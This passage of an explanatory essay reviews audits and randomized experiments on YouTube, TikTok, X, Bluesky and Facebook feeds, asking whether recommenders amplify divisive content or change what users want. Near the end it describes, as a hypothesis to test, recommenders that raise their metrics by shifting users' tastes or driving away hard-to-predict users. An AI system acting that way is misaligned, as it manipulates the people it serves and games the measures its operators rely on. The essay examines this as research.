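The real viewing histories came only from desktop computers. Hosseinmardi said in Wharton's *Research Spotlight Homa Hosseinmardi* that "we cannot blindly generalize these findings to mobile" and that adapting the method to phones would be difficult. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers doubt that this affected the recommendations much but can't rule it out. The compression seriously limits what the experiments can show about gradual influence, since a recommender might respond differently to a person who returns every evening for half a year.

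Scoring videos by channel is another weakness, because a bot that watches an extreme video from a mostly moderate channel gets a moderate score. About 20% of the videos had no score. The main analysis left them out, though the team repeated it with estimated scores as a check. The bots also ran in early 2023, on histories that were up to 15 months old by the end of 2022, so YouTube had changed somewhat since the real users watched those videos.

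### A recommender that YouTube had already corrected

The timing matters more because YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would cut back on recommending "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and harmful misinformation. Its examples were miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and false claims about the September 11 attacks. People could still find the videos by searching, and YouTube might still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

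By June, views of such content from recommendations had fallen by more than half in the United States, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019). In the same post, YouTube banned videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination, and said that people who watched videos that came close to breaking its rules might be shown more suggestions from authoritative sources such as top news channels. In *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, YouTube reported that it had made over 30 changes since January and that Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Human evaluators, including doctors for medical subjects, judged samples of videos, and the company trained software to apply their judgments to the rest.

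Hosseinmardi's bots tested a system that engineers had already altered to make it less likely to recommend extreme videos. The top sidebar suggestion was milder than the rest of the sidebar, which looks like an effect of this work, as one would expect if YouTube was deliberately placing mainstream news there. The 2024 paper limits its conclusions to the period after 2019 and notes that nobody can now rebuild the earlier system to test it.

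Judging by YouTube's own figures, the earlier recommender seems to have promoted more borderline content. If views of that content from recommendations fell by more than half, the old system had been producing more than twice as many as the new one. That would be amplification relative to the corrected version, though some of those viewers would have found the videos anyway, and borderline content overlaps only partly with far-right politics. The 2021 panel study found no large flow of people toward the far right. It is a better guide to the old YouTube because it covers the years before most of the changes took effect, although its method was weaker.

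The audited system was designed to do more than maximize engagement. In a 2021 account, YouTube said that it had added watch time to clicks in 2012 and later began to survey viewers, counting time as "valued" only if they gave the video four or five stars. Software predicted the answers of viewers who did not fill in a survey. YouTube wrote that clicks, watch time and survey answers "can be overruled" by its responsibility to society. *Recommendations*, YouTube's current description of the system, still lists satisfaction surveys, outside evaluators and the reputation of channels. So a mild result in 2023 is weak evidence about how the recommender Russell describes, one trained purely on engagement, would behave.

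YouTube disputes that more extreme videos get more engagement. It reported that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. If that figure is right, the change did not reduce engagement in this instance, but YouTube was defending its own product, and tabloid videos are not political extremism.

### Mental health videos on TikTok

Hosseinmardi has since studied mental health harms on TikTok. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) set up 30 new accounts and ran them from January 1 to 7, 2026. Half began by searching for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half by searching for help, such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day on the main feed, while a language model classified each video by whether it concerned mental health.

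The accounts followed one of three patterns. Engaged accounts watched every video for about seven seconds, then watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest. Avoidant accounts skipped the mental health videos and watched the others for the extra 25 seconds. Passive accounts watched everything for six to eight seconds. None of the accounts liked a video or followed anyone, so they differed mainly in watch time.

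Across 8,727 videos, mental health content made up about 45% of what engaged accounts received, compared with 16–20% for passive accounts and 11–13% for avoidant ones. The opening search had almost no effect on these shares, but it did affect which kinds of videos accounts received. The researchers' software labeled 27% of all videos potentially harmful for engaged accounts that began with a search expressing distress, and 18% for those that began with a search for help. The label covered content on suicide and self-harm, but it more often applied to videos that encouraged self-diagnosis or dismissed real distress with cheerful slogans.

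The differences between the patterns are large and probably real, though the absolute figures are less reliable. In a check of 100 videos, the software caught every mental health video that a human annotator had identified, but more than a third of the videos it flagged were about something else. These false positives also weaken the paper's claim that a single search leaves "a lasting footprint" on accounts that avoid the subject. Every account made such a search, so there was no baseline for how many videos the software would have flagged on an ordinary feed.

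The TikTok audit had no control bot, so it does not contradict the YouTube result. The researchers had the engaged accounts linger on mental health videos, and they had no real person's history to show what a lonely user would have watched otherwise. Jamie and colleagues measured how strongly TikTok responds to watch time, as Haroon's team had measured how YouTube responds to partisan viewing, but neither team could tell whether the recommender went beyond what people would choose. Both of Hosseinmardi's bot studies found that the feed depends heavily on what the account does.

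The YouTube finding is harder to extend to platforms such as TikTok. The 2024 method relies on separating the videos YouTube recommends in its sidebar from the ones users choose. TikTok starts playing a video before the user has chosen anything, and treats a few extra seconds of watching as interest. Someone in distress may stare at a video about suicide without wanting another. Jamie and colleagues describe this as a "misalignment" between what people express when they search and what a system that optimizes engagement infers from it. That is closer to the language of AI safety than anything in the YouTube papers, but they describe a recommender wrongly inferring what people want, whereas Russell claims that recommenders change what people want.

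## What experiments on people show about changing preferences

A bot has no preferences for a recommender to change. In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues calculated "preference" as the gap between two bots' partisan scores. That gap reflects everything that led the real person to more partisan videos, including any influence YouTube had on them in earlier years.

Suppose the control bot's videos average 0.20 and the rule-following bot's average 0.10, so the formula gives a preference of 0.10. One viewer might have been at 0.20 since first opening YouTube. Recommendations might have moved another from 0.05 to 0.20 over years. The formula gives 0.10 for both, although YouTube would be responsible for most of the second viewer's distance from the center. Hosseinmardi and her co-authors acknowledge in their introduction that preferences and platform design influence each other in a feedback loop.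 Later they write of viewers following "their own exogenous preferences", meaning preferences formed outside the system, but the bots could not check where the preferences had formed.

To move someone from 0.05 to 0.20, a recommender would presumably have to keep offering videos further to the right than the ones that person already watched. In Hosseinmardi's bot experiments, YouTube did the opposite for heavy viewers of far-right videos, so its recommendations are unlikely to be pulling those viewers toward more extreme videos now. If YouTube did move them, it probably did so before the 2019 changes, or through a few extreme suggestions that they picked out from many mild ones.

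That reply answers critics who say YouTube pushes people to extremes, but Russell's argument is about predictability. If YouTube gradually turned a man with wide-ranging tastes, including some far-right commentary, into someone who watches little besides one football team's highlights, his clicks would become easier to predict and his partisan score would fall toward zero. The bot experiment would record this as moderation, even though the recommender had changed what he wants.

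Hosseinmardi's team came close to testing this by rescoring the videos for popularity, using views, likes and comments. They found that the recommender had no consistent effect in either direction, which is evidence against a general pull toward popular videos. But someone who watches only videos about model railways is highly predictable without watching anything popular. The bots' results are stronger evidence against Russell's specific claim that recommenders move people toward political extremes, at least for YouTube in 2023.

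Experiments that randomly assign people different feeds can test more directly whether preferences change. Most of them measure political attitudes, which suits Russell's examples but leaves other preferences, such as a taste for one kind of entertainment, largely untested.

### Twenty-three minutes on an imitation of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a website built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, returned about a week later and watched a video that the researchers had assigned. They then chose each next video from a menu of four, watching up to five videos in all. The researchers drew the menus from YouTube's real recommendations but adjusted the mix. A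 balanced menu had two videos on the same side as the video just watched and two on the other side, while a slanted menu had three on the same side and one on the other. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered the questions again.

The slanted menu raised the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12. Participants' own leanings had a smaller effect. They picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random. But they could only partly tell a video's slant from its thumbnail, so they may have found it hard to act on their preferences.

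Attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most differences between the slanted and balanced groups were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The method could detect persuasion, since moderates' attitudes did respond to which side the first video took.

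This is a direct test of preference shift, but a weak one, because the two groups watched nearly the same things. A difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is about a quarter to a half of one video per person. Liu and colleagues note that 23 minutes is long for this kind of research, since the median exposure in the comparable experiments they reviewed was 101 seconds, but the extra time doesn't help much if both groups spend it on similar videos.

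The fourth experiment created a sharper contrast by showing participants fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequences had no additional effect on attitudes, which is further evidence against a rabbit-hole effect within one sitting. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on small groups of susceptible people.

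Haroon's team ran a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent users of YouTube itself. According to Liu and colleagues, the experiment's nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Reordering real feeds

On X, small changes to a feed have shifted people's feelings about their political opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,256 American users installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. The extension passed each person's feed to a language model, which picked out posts expressing hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days of unchanged feeds, the researchers moved such posts down in some people's feeds and added them to others' for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

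Participants rated how warmly they felt toward people in the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise (the interval for the first is 0.15 to 4.06), but the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Adding an average of only 11 posts a day produced the colder ratings.

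This is evidence that people's preferences shifted, if preferences include how people feel about their opponents. It does not show that X's own ranking has the same effect, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

If such nudges add up, as Russell suggests, longer experiments should find larger effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for six months around the 2024 US election. Hadfield-Menell, who had commented on YouTube for *Quanta*, was a co-author. The team randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted posts likely to reduce hostility or added news from reliable sources.

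Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Six months of altered feeds produced no more change than Piccardi's single week. The two teams altered feeds in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that small effects keep accumulating. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect had already leveled off.

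Both teams started from feeds that the platforms had already ranked. Bluesky, a rival to X, lets outsiders write ranking software, so William Brady's team could compare a feed designed to maximize engagement with a chronological one. They assigned 2,000 users to one of these feeds, or to a third that limited the influence of extreme users, for eight weeks around the same election. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed.

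This measures amplification cleanly because the researchers knew exactly how each feed worked. The evidence that the feeds changed people is more limited. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other side, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. A change in their beliefs about other people does not necessarily mean that their own preferences changed.

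### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a deployed recommender changes attitudes. In 2023, X let users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and similar people who stayed on the feed they already used.

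| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. Switching the algorithm on made people 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. It did not change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party.

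The experiment tested amplification as well as preference shift. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organizations were 58% less likely.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It introduced them to conservative activists, whom they started to follow, and people still see posts from accounts they follow after they switch the algorithm off. Among the minority of participants who recorded their feeds, those who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts even in their chronological feeds.

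Some real people on X may therefore have changed like the invented viewer who moved from 0.05 to 0.20. Once someone follows an account, its posts look like something the person asked for. A bot experiment that began at that point would attribute the resulting partisan viewing to the person's preference, even though the algorithm had introduced the account. If YouTube subscriptions work similarly, the finding that subscribers do most of the extremist viewing does little to explain how they first became interested.

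The same explanation casts doubt on the best-known null results. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Stray and colleagues list related experiments that limited reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads, again with no effect. The chronological-feed experiment tested whether removing an algorithm reverses its influence. If people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, it could have had a large influence years earlier even though removing it had no detectable effect.

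The asymmetry on X could arise because people who had turned off the default feed before the study differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they cannot exclude differences in personality. The switching-on results also come from only about 1,200 people, on one platform in one summer.

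### Posts that people engage with but dislike

A recommender can get more engagement from people without changing their preferences. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured what people care about separately from what they click on. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 X users completed a survey covering 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers then compared each person's "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects, with the feed of accounts the person followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts that agreed with them.

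The researchers attribute this to people's readiness to engage with what they disagree with, especially by replying. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more common kinds of engagement, according to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. Similarly, an earlier audit of Twitter, as X was then called, found that ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Stray and colleagues add that users reported feeling angry or sad when they viewed the political posts Twitter's algorithm recommended.

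These two studies test amplification, not whether anyone's values changed. They suggest that X can profit from anger its users already feel, without needing to change their tastes. They also make it harder to infer what people prefer from what they view, as Hosseinmardi does, because people may spend time on things they would rather not see. The comparison with followed accounts also has a weakness, because Gauthier's evidence indicates that the algorithm influences whom people follow.

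### Whether the system gained from the change

In Gauthier's experiment, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations in the group whose opinions shifted. More appealing posts could explain this rise even if nobody's opinions had changed, since posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues say such effects depend on the owner's wishes, which might also explain the conservative tilt. To establish manipulation in Russell's sense, researchers would have to show that people engaged more because their preferences had changed, and that training favored the posts for that reason.

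There is little evidence so far that hostility to the other party makes users more valuable to a platform. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when people's feelings shifted, though their study was too small to detect modest effects. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the altered feeds made people slightly less hostile, and daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

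Even a platform with complete records could mistake learning users' tastes for changing them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed randomly chosen users more videos of celebrities urging them to rest. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75%, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had underestimated demand for celebrity videos and corrected its estimate once people watched them, which would mean that use rose without any change in users' tastes.

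A campaign that gave people a new taste for celebrities could leave a similar record. Luo and colleagues support their explanation by comparing users who had seen different amounts of celebrity content beforehand, but they infer tastes from behavior on the platform. The platform could test whether tastes changed by later showing the same randomly selected videos to people who saw the campaign and people who didn't. Because it assigned people at random, the two groups should have had the same existing taste for celebrities. If people who saw the campaign clicked on 14% of the celebrity videos and everyone else clicked on 10%, the campaign would have changed the users. If both groups clicked on 10%, the campaign would have changed only what the recommender had learned about them. A survey could then help distinguish a new taste from mere familiarity.

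Companies already run experiments large enough to test whether recommendations change preferences. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test in which Netflix randomly recommended certain categories more often, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The test was designed to estimate how recommendations affect viewing, but it could also have measured changes in preferences if Netflix had followed it with a period of identical recommendations for everyone.

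The company would also have to track people who leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that an algorithm can do better on its metrics by driving away the users it predicts badly. The remaining users would then be more predictable on average, as Russell expects, even though nobody's tastes had changed.

Finally, the company would have to find out what its training had rewarded. It could train one recommender to maximize the next click and another to maximize engagement over several months, then give each to a random group of users. If Russell is right, the second should sometimes give up a likely click to show a video that makes the user more profitable later. But a recommender may also give up clicks to learn what someone likes. The company could therefore train a third to maximize engagement over the same period, but calculate its rewards as if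 users' tastes never changed. If the third didn't favor the videos that the second gave up clicks to show, the second would have been recommending them because it benefited from changing users' tastes.

The calculation would need a model that infers tastes from choices, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated users, and it would make the same disputed assumption about how tastes and choices are related. Outside researchers could try a small version on Bluesky. Their results would show what long-horizon training can do to real people. Finding out whether YouTube's recommender was trained in a way that rewarded changing users' tastes would require YouTube's own records.
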